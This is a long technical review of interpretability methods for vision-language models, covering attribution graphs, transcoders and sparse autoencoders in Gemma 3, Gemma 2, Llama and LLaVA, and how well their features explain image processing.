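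The completeness score is (0.95 + 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.72 × 0.30) / 2.62 = 0.77, about the same as the per-layer example from Ameisen and colleagues. But the two text nodes each score 0.95, while the image node scores 0.30. Half of the influence on the answer starts at the image error node, so the graph doesn't explain how the model recognised a planet. A reader who saw only the path from "planet" to "say Mars" would have no reason to suspect that this explanation is missing.

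Papers should therefore report completeness separately for image and text positions, along with the four source shares. The replacement score of 0.40 suggests that there is a problem, but not where it is.

Even the separate scores can overstate how much a multimodal graph explains. Both formulas count an embedding as explained, which is reasonable for a word, but they treat a soft token the same way even though it has no label. If a soft token fed the "Mars" logit directly through attention, that path would get a perfect score but explain almost nothing about the picture.

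Pruning also affects a graph's score. Ameisen and colleagues count pruned nodes as errors, and cutting their acronym graph from 236 nodes to 55 lowered its completeness score from 0.87 to 0.70. For Gemma 3, a fair score would also have to count the influence of the image features that the software drops before pruning.

Scores are also hard to compare between dictionaries with different numbers of active features. In Zhuo and colleagues' tests on text, JumpReLU left the most variance unexplained of four methods (FVU 32%) but had the second-best replacement score, 0.589. It used 452 active features per token, compared with 360 for the best method, and the extra features gave influence more paths around the error nodes.

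### What frozen attention leaves out

Neither score detects when a graph leaves attention unexplained, so a graph with no error nodes could still omit the step that decided the answer.

Ameisen and colleagues found such a case in a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for text that follows "(b)", but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. They later found three features that seem to mark the correct option, and interventions showed that these features were crucial. The earlier example of the red and blue cups has the same structure, with image tokens in place of the options.

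Attention scores can be split into contributions from features, much as the graph splits a pre-activation. Leaving aside normalisation and position, a head scores how strongly position i should read from position j as

score = x_iᵀ M x_j

where M is a fixed matrix. Writing each vector as a sum of feature activations a times decoder vectors d turns the score into a sum over pairs of features, one from each position:

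a_s a_u (d_sᵀ M d_u)

For the question about the left cup, a large term might pair a "left" feature in the question with a "left side" feature on an image token, which would explain why the model attended to that cup. The attention weight also depends on the scores of all the other positions, so it is useful to compare the scores of the two cups.

The number of feature pairs is a serious obstacle. With 48 active features per layer, a head in layer 20 of Gemma 3 could draw on 912 earlier features at each position. This gives about 830,000 pairs between one text position and one image token, or 213 million between that text position and the whole image. Ameisen and colleagues also warn that the relevant behaviour may be spread over several heads.

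Yang and colleagues freeze the attention weights in their Gemma 3 graphs, and Damianos and colleagues don't describe a breakdown of attention scores, so neither trace shows why a text position attended to a particular image token. The library by Draye and colleagues also freezes attention. They call attention attribution an important next step and cite 2025 work on it by Kamath and colleagues.

A simpler experiment could at least show whether the model's choice of cup depends on attention. Researchers could run the model on "What colour is the left cup?" but insert the attention weights from the question about the right cup. If the answer changes from red to blue, the choice depends on those weights, and the ordinary graph leaves out that dependence.

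### Can a transcoder be accurate for the wrong reason?

A transcoder can reproduce an MLP's output without imitating its computation. The Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of interpretability articles from Anthropic, describes a toy case in which a model computes the absolute value of each input number with two neurons:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

On the input (1, −1, 1), three such neurons are active, one for each number. If the training data repeat this input often, a transcoder can memorise it with one active feature instead of three. A feature with activation (x₁ − x₂ + x₃)/3 and decoder vector (1, 1, 1) gives exactly the right output. But if x₂ changes to −0.4, the feature gives (0.8, 0.8, 0.8) instead of the correct output, (1, 0.4, 1).

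Images may encourage this kind of shortcut because many soft tokens, such as those for blank sky, are nearly alike.

The difference shows up in the Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes per small change in each input. Alignment is the cosine similarity between two networks' Jacobians, where 1 means the networks respond in the same proportions and 0 means their responses are unrelated. In the toy example, the alignment is only 0.58 even though the reconstruction is perfect.

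Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) applied this test to real models in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the alignment between the Gemma Scope 2 transcoder and the MLP was about 0.3. Nearly all of that alignment came from what they call neuron features, whose encoder and decoder vectors both closely match those of a single MLP neuron. The remaining features alone had an alignment of about 0.05.

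Neuron features are a small part of the dictionary but are active often:

| Gemma Scope 2 transcoder, Gemma 3 4B, two-thirds depth | Average active features per token | Neuron features in dictionary | Share of activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller number of active features | 47 | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Larger number of active features | 154 | 12.7% | 66.6% |

They also trained pairs of TopK transcoders that differed only in their random starting values. Of about a million features, only 22,000 had a close match in the other run, and nearly half of those were neuron features. A feature that appears in only one run is a weak basis for a claim about the model.

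These results raise the question of whether transcoders are needed. Shabalin and Piotrowski built a replacement model without them by keeping only each MLP's most active neurons and training a linear correction to the output. In Gemma 3 4B, this model had a much higher FVU than the transcoders but a lower KL divergence from the original model, so some of what transcoders reconstruct seems to have little effect on the output. In attribution graphs, Gemma Scope 2 transcoders had higher replacement scores than the neurons at practical sparsity levels, but TopK transcoders, the type used in both Gemma 3 traces, did not.

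Gemma 3 normalises each MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream, which most models don't do. Its transcoders have higher KL divergence than Llama and Qwen transcoders with similar numbers of active features, and Shabalin and Piotrowski link this difference to the normalisation step. Normalisation makes the size of each feature's contribution depend on all the others. A trace should therefore specify whether its transcoders reproduce the MLP's output before or after normalisation. If they reproduce it before, the graph needs another frozen factor for the normalisation.

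Transcoders still have advantages over neurons. In a test of 1,500 common two-word phrases, the transcoder feature chosen for a phrase was most active on that phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the chosen neuron almost never was. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", it used three neurons that also respond to unrelated things, whereas the transcoder combined neurons into features specific to red. Transcoder features might also be better than neurons at isolating fine visual distinctions.

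The comparison used base models on text, whereas the Gemma 3 traces use the instruction-tuned model on images. Checking how many of Yang and colleagues' features match neurons would require only the weights. Finding how often those features are active on soft tokens would also require running the model on images.

### Do cross-layer transcoders skip steps?

Cross-layer transcoders would reduce the duplicate features in image graphs, but they can also hide intermediate steps in the model's computation. Suppose a model computes C from its input in layer 1, then D from C in layer 2. A per-layer transcoder needs one active feature for each step. A cross-layer transcoder can use a single layer 1 feature that writes C to the first layer's output and D to the second's. Training for sparsity favors this because it halves the number of active features, but the resulting graph doesn't show that D depends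 on C.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (Georg Lange and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the problem with a toy model of Boolean logic whose true circuit was known. The cross-layer transcoder replaced that circuit's chain of several steps with a sum of one-step circuits that produced the same behaviour.

One possible check is to try unusual inputs, where a shortcut should fail. In an online discussion of the work, Lange agreed that this might be feasible in real language models but argued that passing the check wouldn't prove faithfulness. For example, if one program multiplies by repeated addition and another uses the method taught in school, their answers will match on every input.

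Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge the risk. On a prompt about capitals, a per-layer graph showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over several layers, but the cross-layer graph left out this interaction. They defend the cross-layer design, arguing that merging repeated features makes graphs easier to read and that one missing feature is less likely to break a long chain.

In preliminary work on two text models, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. This fits Lange and colleagues' concern, but a feature can differ from every neuron and still describe a real computation.

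Cross-layer transcoders can obscure the depth at which image and text information combine. A feature that reads at layer 12 and writes at layer 20 could make them appear to combine eight layers too early. The published Gemma 3 traces avoid this fault by using per-layer transcoders. If researchers switch to cross-layer ones, comparing both kinds of graph on the same prompt would help expose the error.

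### Interventions in the original model

Researchers can test a graph in the original model by making the same kind of feature change as in the Mars and Earth swap. Adding the change to the real MLP's output preserves the part of that output that the transcoder failed to reproduce.

Ameisen and colleagues compared the graph's influence scores with the measured effects that removing one feature had on another, and found a rank correlation of 0.72 across many features. They also made the same changes in the local replacement model and in the original model. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Paths from a picture to an answer may cross dozens of layers in Gemma 3, so testing neighbouring features would provide little evidence about the whole path.

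Those experiments also held attention fixed. Repeating each intervention with attention free to change would show how much of the effect the graph leaves out.

A control feature should come from the same layer as the feature under test and have a similar decoder length and activation. Sadanandan and Behzadan used a control with similar activation for MedGemma. For pictures, the control should also be active on a similar number of soft tokens, because changing a feature at 60 positions disturbs the model more than changing it at one.

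Tests that remove image patches also need a comparison with random patches. If removing the ten highest-scoring patches lowers a word's probability from 0.60 to 0.40, but removing ten random neighbouring patches lowers it to 0.45, the ranking accounts for only 0.05 of the 0.20 drop. Setting patches to zero also creates an input unlike any normal picture, so it would be useful to repeat the test using patches from another photograph as replacements.

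The cleanest comparison uses two pictures that differ in one attribute, such as the same cup in red and in blue. Every Gemma 3 picture uses the same grid of soft tokens, so researchers can copy features between matching positions. Let m be the logit for "red" minus the logit for "blue". The share of the difference that the copied features account for is

(m_patched − m_red) / (m_blue − m_red)

If m is 4 for the red cup and −4 for the blue one, and copying the blue cup's features into the red cup's run changes m to 0, those features account for half the difference. The copying should not change the answer to "What object is this?" Mars and Earth make a less precise pair because they differ in colour, clouds and surface features.

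Comparing paired inputs can also reveal features that a graph omits because they are inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found suppressed features by comparing prompts about known and unknown people. Researchers could search for a missing "six" feature in the same way, by comparing two versions of a photograph of a hand, one with five fingers and one with six.

### Which tests do the Gemma 3 traces report?

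The table covers the main text of Yang and colleagues' paper and the whole of Damianos and colleagues'.

| Test | Yang and colleagues | Damianos and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| FVU | Yes, by layer | Yes, averaged over layers |
| FVU on image tokens alone | No | No |
| Full replacement model compared with original on image prompts | No | No |
| Replacement and completeness scores | No | No |
| Error influence split by modality | No | No |
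| Explanation of attention weights | No | No |
| Comparison with neurons or a second training run | No | No, but compared with SAEs |
| Feature interventions in the original model | No, in the replacement model | No, only patch removal |
| Matched random features or patches | No | No, but tested questions unrelated to the picture |
| Pictures that differ in one attribute | No, but compared Mars with Earth | No |

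Yang and colleagues claim in their abstract that steering and patching prove that the circuits are causal, but no result in the main text shows how closely the replacement model follows Gemma on images. Damianos and colleagues more cautiously advise readers to treat traces as approximations for diagnosis.

Several of the missing tests would take little compute. Both groups have already trained transcoders, so they could compare the replacement model with Gemma just by running both on a set of image prompts. They could calculate the scores, including the split between image and text errors, from graphs that include the error nodes. Testing whether the same features appear after a second training run would take far more compute, although retraining the transcoders for a few layers would be enough for a first estimate.

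## Do image tokens activate the same features as words?

In some models, image tokens activate the same features as words, mostly in later layers, but a feature that is active on both a picture and a word may still work differently in each. A graph can hide this difference. If a node labelled "dog" lies between a photograph and an answer, readers will probably assume that the model represents the photograph the same way it represents the word.

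### Three meanings of "the same feature"

Researchers who call pictures and words aligned may mean any of these:

- The same dictionary feature is active on a picture of a dog and on the word "dog".
- The model represents dogs with the same direction in activation space for pictures and for words.
- Changing the feature has the same effect on the output at an image token as at a word.

A feature can activate equally on a word and a picture even when their vectors differ. As an invented example, suppose the residual stream has two numbers, the word "dog" produces (3, 0), and a soft token for a picture of a dog produces (3, 4). A feature whose encoder and decoder vectors are both (1, 0) has an activation of 3 on each, although the cosine similarity between the word and picture vectors is only 0.6. Removing the feature leaves (0, 0) for the word and (0, 4) for the picture. If later layers also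 use the second number to promote the answer "dog", the picture will still promote that answer after the edit, but the word won't.

### Which text features are active on pictures?

In 2024, Anthropic reported that features from SAEs trained only on Claude 3 Sonnet's text activations were also active on images. *Line of Sight* (2025) gives the Golden Gate Bridge feature as an example, and extends the approach to an open model, LLaVA-NeXT, with SAEs trained on a mix of image and text tokens. Examples like the bridge show that some text features are also active on images, but not how much of an image an SAE trained on text can describe.

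Olson and colleagues compared the two kinds of input in LLaVA. They asked the model to define a class of object, such as a clock, without a picture. They then showed it a picture of that class and asked for a description that didn't name the object. For nearly all the classes they examined, similar SAE features were active in both cases. However, they took the features for the picture from the model's response, so the overlap is between two pieces of text about the same class. It provides little evidence about the image tokens, and they call the result qualitative.

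Chen, Gallifant and colleagues looked at the image tokens directly, in a work-in-progress post on the forum LessWrong. They took SAEs trained on text from the first-generation Gemma 2B and applied them to a LLaVA-style model built on it. For each of 100 classes of small photographs, they listed the features that came up most often, after discarding features that came up for too many pictures:

| Pictures | Top feature at layer 0 | Top feature at layer 12 |
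|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | Cooking recipes and server deployment (30 of 100) | Oceanic fauna and their habitats (77) |
| Skyscrapers | Real estate listings and office spaces (11) | Buildings and structures (87) |
| Clouds | Possessive pronouns (4) | Divine creation and celestial glory (92) |

At layer 0, only the skyscraper label has a plausible link to the pictures, and that feature appeared for only 11 of the 100. By layer 12, all three labels fit fairly well. The second most common layer 12 feature for clouds, found on 89 of the 100 pictures, was labeled as cloud computing. Cloud servers don't look like clouds, so this feature probably responds to something connected with the word "cloud". Its label, which comes from text, may also be too narrow.

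Chen and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the features and report that it came close to the image encoder's score, a macro F1 of 0.85. This is weaker evidence than the table, because a classifier needs only features that differ between dolphins and skyscrapers, and the cooking-recipe feature could help with that just as much as a correctly labelled one. A dictionary of random directions would be a good baseline.

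*Sparse Circuits of Vision Language Alignment* introduces the Joint Sparse Autoencoder, a dictionary that factorises vision and language activations together to find shared features. In LLaVA, it finds highly correlated pairs of vision and language units that form circuits for concepts such as food. The correlations are evidence that the units in a pair tend to be active on matching content, but they don't establish that the units share a direction, or that one affects the other in the way an edge in an attribution graph would imply.

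### Where do image tokens start to look like text?

Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, followed image tokens through every layer of a model they built. They connected CLIP, an image encoder trained to match pictures with captions, to Gemma 2 2B, and trained only a linear projector between them. Because the language model's weights never changed, text-trained SAEs from the first Gemma Scope collection still worked on it. Researchers can't be sure that text-trained SAEs will work on an ordinary LLaVA, because training on images also changes its language model.

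The projector learned from 595,000 captioned pictures and then 665,000 examples of instructions and answers. The resulting model worked, but it scored only 39.6 on GQA, a benchmark of questions about objects and their relations, compared with 62.0 for LLaVA-1.5.

Venhoff and colleagues used three measures. The first is the SAE's reconstruction error at layer ℓ, averaged over the N image tokens v_i:

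E(ℓ) = (1/N) Σ ‖v_i − SAE_ℓ(v_i)‖²

The second is the share of the dictionary's D features that are active on an average token:

S(ℓ) = (1/(N·D)) Σ (number of features active on v_i)

In a dictionary of 16,384 features, for example, a share of 0.005 means about 82 active features. If many more were active on an image token, that would suggest that the SAE is reconstructing an unfamiliar vector from features that fit it poorly.

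The third measure tests whether the features' labels describe the picture. At each layer, Venhoff and colleagues took the three most strongly active features over all image tokens, leaving out features that were active on more than 5% of the pictures or more than 0.5% of the text used to label the features. They gave the labels and the picture to GPT-4o and asked whether any label strongly matched something in the picture.

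For comparison, they wrote the answer to each question into a text-only prompt, which gave the language model similar information in words. All three measures converged around layer 18 of 26, by which point the error and the share of active features had fallen and labels matched the pictures much more often. This is consistent with the joint features that Yang and colleagues reported from around layer 20 of 34 in Gemma 3.

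The measures used by Venhoff and colleagues support a weaker claim than their conclusion that the image is "fully mapped" onto the language model's features by these layers. The third measure requires only one of three labels to fit, so a picture of a dog chasing a red ball past a fence would pass even if "dogs" were the only good label. This measure also needs a baseline with mismatched pictures. If each label had a 10% chance of fitting a random picture, at least one of the three would fit 27% of the time.

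The error measure has a different weakness because, unlike FVU, it isn't divided by the variance. If image vectors are ten times as long as text vectors, the same relative error gives a squared error 100 times as large. Part of the early gap could therefore come from vector length. The third measure doesn't have this problem, and it shows the same late change.

### How can early layers use vectors that the text dictionary can't describe?

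A text dictionary contains directions that are common in text. The language model's weights have no such restriction, since they multiply whatever vector arrives.

Suppose the residual stream has three numbers, text in the early layers uses only the first two, and the dictionary has no feature for the third. The dictionary reconstructs a soft token of (0, 0, 5) as (0, 0, 0), with a squared error of 25. But if an MLP neuron gives the third number a weight of 0.4, its activation on this token is 2. If the neuron's output direction is (1, 0, 0), it adds (2, 0, 0), which the dictionary can describe. The layer's output therefore depends on the image vector, even though the dictionary reconstructed that vector as zero.

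Training encourages such routes. The projector's loss depends only on the words the model produces, so a soft token need not resemble the embedding of "dog" if the frozen layers can use it to produce the right words.

The example also makes the result at layer 18 harder to interpret. The original (0, 0, 5) stays in the residual stream until some layer cancels it. The error can therefore fall because the model removes the unfamiliar part, or because a later layer's SAE, a different dictionary, has a feature for it. Only the first would mean that the model had re-expressed the image in terms of its text features. Researchers could distinguish the two by applying one layer's SAE to the image tokens of neighbouring layers.

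The risk for circuit tracing is in the early layers, where text-trained transcoders might leave large error nodes on image tokens or split the tokens among features with irrelevant labels, such as cooking recipes. This may not happen in Gemma 3, whose language model learned from images during pre-training.

### Does the same thing happen in every model?

*Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (Kravets, Li et al., 2026) repeated the measurements with three image encoders and three frozen language models. The late convergence recurred in Gemma 2 2B and 9B but not in Llama 3.1 8B. In Llama, image tokens had high reconstruction error and many active features at every depth, and the labels rarely matched the picture.

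The Llama model could still answer questions about images. With DINOv2 as the encoder, it scored 41.0 on GQA, compared with 43.5 for Gemma 2 2B. On POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if a particular object is in an image, both models were 76.63% accurate. So late convergence can't be a general requirement for understanding images.

Kravets and colleagues suggest that Llama's internal space is harder for a projector to target. The SAEs may also be partly responsible, because those for Llama and Gemma come from different projects and might differ in how well they handle unfamiliar vectors. Running two independently trained SAEs on the same Llama model would help separate these explanations.

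### What if training forces a match?

The main proposal from Kravets and colleagues is a training method, VISTA, which adds the SAE's reconstruction error to the projector's loss:

L = L_words + (1/|M|) Σ ‖SAE_ℓ(v_ℓ) − v_ℓ‖², over the layers ℓ in M

L_words is the usual loss for predicting the text, v_ℓ is an image token's vector at layer ℓ, and M is the set of layers where the penalty applies. The encoder, the language model and the SAEs stay frozen. In the main experiments, M contains the first five layers. Of the configurations tested, this one kept benchmark performance closest to the ordinary model's. Applying the penalty to all layers made the labels match less often in the last layers.

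With the penalty, image tokens had reconstruction error and sparsity similar to those of text tokens from the first layer onward in all three language models. The matching rate, a version of Venhoff and colleagues' third measure, roughly tripled on average for DINOv2 with Gemma 2 2B. It reached 0.63 on ordinary pictures and 0.58 on a set that included sketches, clip art and paintings.

The lower error is expected because the training minimised it. The matching rate is better evidence because the loss does not use labels. A projector could in principle reduce the penalty by mapping a picture of a dog to a vector that resembles text about tax law. The word loss discourages this, and the matching rate indicates that the features often fit the picture.

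### Are the features active in the right place?

A feature's label can match the picture even when the feature is active on the wrong part of it. Kravets and colleagues tested for this using 380 photographs in which people had drawn boxes around the objects. They took the strongest features whose labels named an object in the picture and checked whether the image token where each feature was most active lay inside that object's box.

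| Encoder | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.201 | 0.642 | 0.261 |
| I-JEPA | 0.702 | 0.717 | 0.770 |
| DINOv2 | 0.927 | 0.918 | 0.913 |

DINOv2 and I-JEPA learned from images alone, while CLIP learned by matching whole images with captions. Kravets and colleagues argue that CLIP's training does little to keep each object's information at the matching patch. If a box covers a fifth of the image, a random token would land inside it 20% of the time, so a score of 0.201 could be close to chance.

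But the encoder can't be the whole explanation. CLIP was frozen in all three models, yet its score rose from 0.201 to 0.642 when Gemma 2 9B replaced the 2B version. The encoder's output must therefore contain more information about location than the smaller model's features showed. The projector and the language model also affect where that information becomes visible.

CLIP's scores are another reason to be cautious about the grid positions in Gemma 3 graphs, because SigLIP also learned from captions. Kravets and colleagues didn't test SigLIP, and its score is hard to guess because the scores in the CLIP row vary widely.

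### Do pictures and words share a direction?

The best measurements of direction come from joint embedding models such as CLIP, which map a whole image and a whole caption to one vector each in a shared space. The layers of a multimodal language model instead have a vector for each image or text token, so the results may not carry over.

In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, an ICML workshop paper, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) trained one SAE on image vectors and another on caption vectors. They paired features that tended to be active on matching pictures and captions, then compared their decoder vectors. For a pair of baseball features, the correlation between activations was 0.67, but the cosine similarity between decoder vectors was only 0.58, an angle of about 55 degrees. In all four joint embedding models they tested, including CLIP and SigLIP 2, even the most strongly correlated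 pairs usually pointed in different directions.

Some of this distance may come from randomness in SAE training. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that transcoders trained on the same text with different random starting values shared few closely matching features. The distance between two SAEs trained on the same images with different starting values would therefore be a useful baseline for the distance between an image SAE and a text SAE.

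If the directions do differ, ordinary training can split one concept into two features. Let φ and ψ be the picture and word directions for baseball, each of length 1, with cosine similarity ρ. If one feature has to serve both, its best direction lies halfway between them, and it misses a share

(1 − ρ)/2

of each vector's squared length. For ρ = 0.58, that is 21%. Two separate features would miss nothing, so an SAE with enough room can lower its error by learning both. A smaller SAE may have to merge directions that are close together, and Lee and colleagues show that it may merge different concepts this way. Both outcomes matter for a graph of Gemma 3. Separate picture and word features could stand for one concept, while a joint feature could result from a dictionary that is too small.

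*Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-Language Model Embedding Spaces*, from Harvard's Kempner Institute, describes a similar split in joint embedding models, where most SAE concepts are active almost exclusively for one modality. But many image concepts have text counterparts that point in similar directions and are active on matching inputs. Counting only features active for both modalities would miss these links.

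Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, put more weight on features that both modalities share. They assume that a shared concept should have the same average squared activation in pictures and in text, and add a small term to the SAE's loss to encourage this. In the resulting dictionaries, they find that the alignment between pictures and captions comes entirely from shared features. Features specific to one modality account for the modality gap, the tendency of picture and caption vectors to occupy separate regions. Removing those features closed the gap without harming the models' performance.

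Lee and colleagues assume that a picture and its caption contain exactly the same concepts with the same strengths, so their model can explain the gap only by differences in direction. Dhimoïla and colleagues allow for content that only the picture or only the caption has, such as the way a photograph is cropped. Real captions leave out most of what a picture shows, so this assumption is more realistic. But it doesn't explain the baseball pair, where both features seem to represent the same thing.

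The two groups also disagree about whether to encourage shared features during training. *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders* (2026) does so with a loss on matched pairs, and reports more multimodal concepts for both CLIP and CLAP, a similar model for audio and text. Lee and colleagues instead train separate SAEs and afterwards pair up the features whose activations correlate best. They tested the methods on CLIP by using the features to find the right caption for a picture:

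| Method | Right caption ranked first | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| One SAE for both | 6.1% | 0.090 |
| With Dhimoïla and colleagues' loss | 4.7% | 0.091 |
| With the group-sparse loss | 7.1% | 0.105 |
| Separate SAEs, paired afterwards | 16.0% | 0.089 |

Features from separate transcoders for Gemma 3's image and text tokens would need to be paired in a similar way. Comparing their vectors alone could miss a pair like the baseball features. But correlations are harder to compute in a language model, because an image's 256 soft tokens have no natural one-to-one match with the words of a caption. Researchers would first have to combine activations across the whole image and across the whole caption. Lee and colleagues leave models like LLaVA to future work.

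*SAVERA* (2026), a method for connecting a frozen image encoder to a frozen language model, uses a single sparse encoder to produce features for both pictures and text, but a separate decoder for each. A feature can therefore have the same index for pictures and text but a different direction for each.

### Does changing a feature have the same effect?

Kravets and colleagues tested whether features learned from text can change what a model reports about a picture. To remove an object, they subtracted a text feature's decoder direction from the image tokens inside the object's box, and to replace it they added the direction for something else:

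v′ = v − β · d_remove

v′ = v + α · d_add

They used α = β = 10 and made the change in the first three layers of the Gemma models. A language model then judged the new descriptions of 100 photographs. A description scored 0 if the edit failed, 1 if it worked but introduced false details, and 2 if it worked without them. The table gives the mean scores for Gemma 2 2B, with and without VISTA's penalty during training:

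| Encoder | Removal, without | Removal, with | Replacement, without | Replacement, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| I-JEPA | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| DINOv2 | 0.22 | 1.43 | 0.06 | 1.46 |

With DINOv2, the penalty made a large difference. The best methods that edit features inside the image encoder scored 1.06 for removal and 0.99 for replacement. VISTA's mean scores were 35% and 47% higher, though this doesn't mean that 35% more objects disappeared. Removal succeeded in 96 of the 100 photographs, but in 49 of them the description also gained false details. For example, after a cat was removed from a couch, the model described a person in a red scarf sitting there.

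With CLIP, the penalty made image tokens look more like text but made the edits slightly less successful. This is probably because the information about the cat isn't on the tokens inside the cat's box, so changing those tokens doesn't remove it. Changing every image token affected more of the answer but also made the model describe things that weren't in the picture.

It is also unclear from the DINOv2 scores how much of the gain comes from shared features. Kravets and colleagues used the same value of 10 for the models trained without the penalty. If the penalty made image vectors shorter, the same edit would be a larger relative change and might work better for that reason alone. Scaling each edit to the length of the vector would remove this difference. Testing edits in random directions, with the same length, would show how much any large disturbance changes the answer.

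The third meaning of alignment also requires the edit to work the same way on words. Kravets and colleagues tested this on one photograph of a cat on a couch, using a direction that subtracts "cat" and adds "dog". Applying it to the image tokens produced a dog on a couch with a pillow, while applying it to the words of the prompt produced a dog playing in the grass with a cat next to it. The direction promoted "dog" in both cases but removed the cat only when applied to the image tokens. A larger test could apply equal edits to an image token and a word, then compare how the logits for "dog" and "cat" change.

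### Does forced alignment explain ordinary models?

VISTA changes only the projector, but this produces a model with different abilities. Its GQA scores fell with every encoder in both Gemma models and rose with every encoder in Llama:

| Encoder | Gemma 2 2B, without → with | Gemma 2 9B, without → with | Llama 3.1 8B, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 42.95 → 41.00 | 49.62 → 44.16 | 41.31 → 44.47 |
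| I-JEPA | 40.46 → 39.20 | 44.85 → 42.44 | 39.64 → 44.46 |
| DINOv2 | 43.50 → 42.10 | 47.43 → 47.27 | 41.03 → 51.61 |

The penalty also hurt Gemma 2 2B on a benchmark other than GQA. Its score on the perception part of MME fell by 5% with CLIP, 6% with DINOv2 and 21% with I-JEPA, possibly because the penalty discourages the projector from passing on visual details for which text has no feature. But the penalty helped Llama, where Kravets and colleagues suggest that it acts as a regulariser, a constraint that keeps training from settling on a poor solution.

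A trace of a VISTA model therefore can't replace a trace of the ordinary one. If a dog feature is active on the VISTA model's image tokens in the first layer, the training may have put it there, and the ordinary Gemma 2 model probably has no such feature in that layer. With Llama and DINOv2, the VISTA and ordinary models differ by more than ten points on GQA, so they must process many pictures differently.

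VISTA helps explain why the early mismatch exists in ordinary models. Venhoff and colleagues suggest a fundamental misalignment between the image encoder's output and the language model's early layers. But Kravets and colleagues removed the mismatch in the same pairing, CLIP with Gemma 2 2B, using the same kind of linear projector. A linear map can therefore produce text-like image tokens, but ordinary training doesn't select it because the loss rewards only the right words. Gemma's drop in performance suggests that text-like tokens may not be the best input for that model, even when they are easier to interpret.

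## How does image information reach the answer in LLaVA-style models?

Nobody appears to have published a transcoder attribution graph of a LLaVA-style model or of Qwen-VL, Alibaba's series of vision-language models. The evidence on how these models use images comes from deleting or replacing activations, training sparse autoencoders, and searching for the attention heads and neurons that a task depends on. The results suggest that much of the image information leaves the image tokens before those tokens come to resemble words.

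### When do image tokens stop affecting the answer?

*Line of Sight* examines a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-NeXT model, which connects the CLIP image encoder to a 32-layer language model through a two-layer MLP. The researchers set the residual stream to zero at every image token, one layer at a time, and had GPT-4o-mini rate the coherence of the model's resulting description of the image. Zeroing the image tokens in early layers ruined the description, but after layer 12 it made almost no difference. The researchers conclude that the model has moved the image information to text tokens by then.

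Coherence is a weak measure of this, because a fluent description of the wrong picture would score well too. Zero vectors are also unlike anything the early layers normally receive, so they may garble the text even where it doesn't depend on the picture.

A steering experiment gives better evidence because it measures content. For pairs of ImageNet classes, the researchers averaged the image-token vectors of each class and took the difference. They added this difference to every image token of a picture from the first class. When they steered a picture of hay bales towards "pizza", the model described a picnic, so the outdoor setting survived the edit. Steering worked best in the early layers and weakened with depth, which agrees with the zeroing experiment. However, residual-stream vectors usually grow with depth, so the same addition may be a smaller relative change in later layers.

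The timing also fits *Cross modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), which finds that LLaVA models combine a picture with a question in two distinct stages, the first in the lower layers.

Directions taken from words, when applied to image tokens, steered the description no better than a random vector did. The researchers tried both the difference between the output vectors for two class names and the difference between the activations that the names produce inside the model.

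### What do sparse features show in LLaVA-NeXT?

*Line of Sight* also trained SAEs at layers 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24, on image and text tokens from a dataset of 1.2 million captioned pictures. Each SAE has about 32,000 features, with an average of five active per token. As few as 20 of these features could reproduce most of the effect of a steering vector.

When the researchers replaced the image-token activations with the SAE's reconstructions, accuracy on three visual question-answering benchmarks fell only slightly. When they did this at every token, accuracy fell almost to chance. They attribute this larger drop to the training data, which consisted mainly of captions, whereas the benchmarks use multiple-choice questions. For an SAE well above layer 12, a small drop on image tokens would be weak evidence that the reconstruction is good, because if the model hardly uses those tokens by then,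 a bad reconstruction would do no harm either.

Human raters then looked at a sample of features and neurons. For each one, they viewed the images and the texts that activate it separately and described what each set had in common. If the two descriptions matched, the feature or neuron counted as multimodal. The shares of multimodal features and multimodal neurons both rose with depth.

This rise continues past the layers where the image tokens seem to lose most of their influence. A late feature that matches both a picture and a word can therefore contribute little to the answer when it is active on an image token. An attribution graph would show this by giving the feature a small total influence.

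Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024) automated the labelling of features in *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models*. They trained an SAE with 131,072 features at layer 25 of LLaVA-NeXT 8B and ran about 47,000 pictures through it. For each feature, they took the five pictures with the highest average activation and blacked out everything except the most active regions. A larger vision-language model, LLaVA-OneVision 72B, then described what the visible regions had in common, or reported that it found no explanation.

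To check a label, they had a segmentation program outline the labelled thing in the picture. The score was the area shared by the outline and the feature's active region, divided by the total area the two covered. The average was 0.20, compared with 0.005 for random pictures. Labels for materials scored highest (0.39) and labels for colours lowest (0.10). A good label can still score 0.20, because a feature active only on a dog's head, for example, might cover a fifth of the dog.

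GPT-4o judged 89% of the labels consistent with the active regions, but human experts accepted only 75% in a sample of 60. The overlap scores came from the same five pictures that produced the labels, so they don't show whether a label predicts where the feature is active in a new picture. Paulo and colleagues' test for text features is stricter because it requires predictions on other texts.

A feature's label can reveal little about its effect on the model's answer. In a steering experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave the model a blank white picture, asked what it saw, and raised each of 100 object features in turn. Only 11 of them changed the answer. They note that steering depends heavily on the prompt, and a white picture may be an unusually hard case. Still, a feature labelled "train tracks" may respond to train tracks without being able to make the model mention them.

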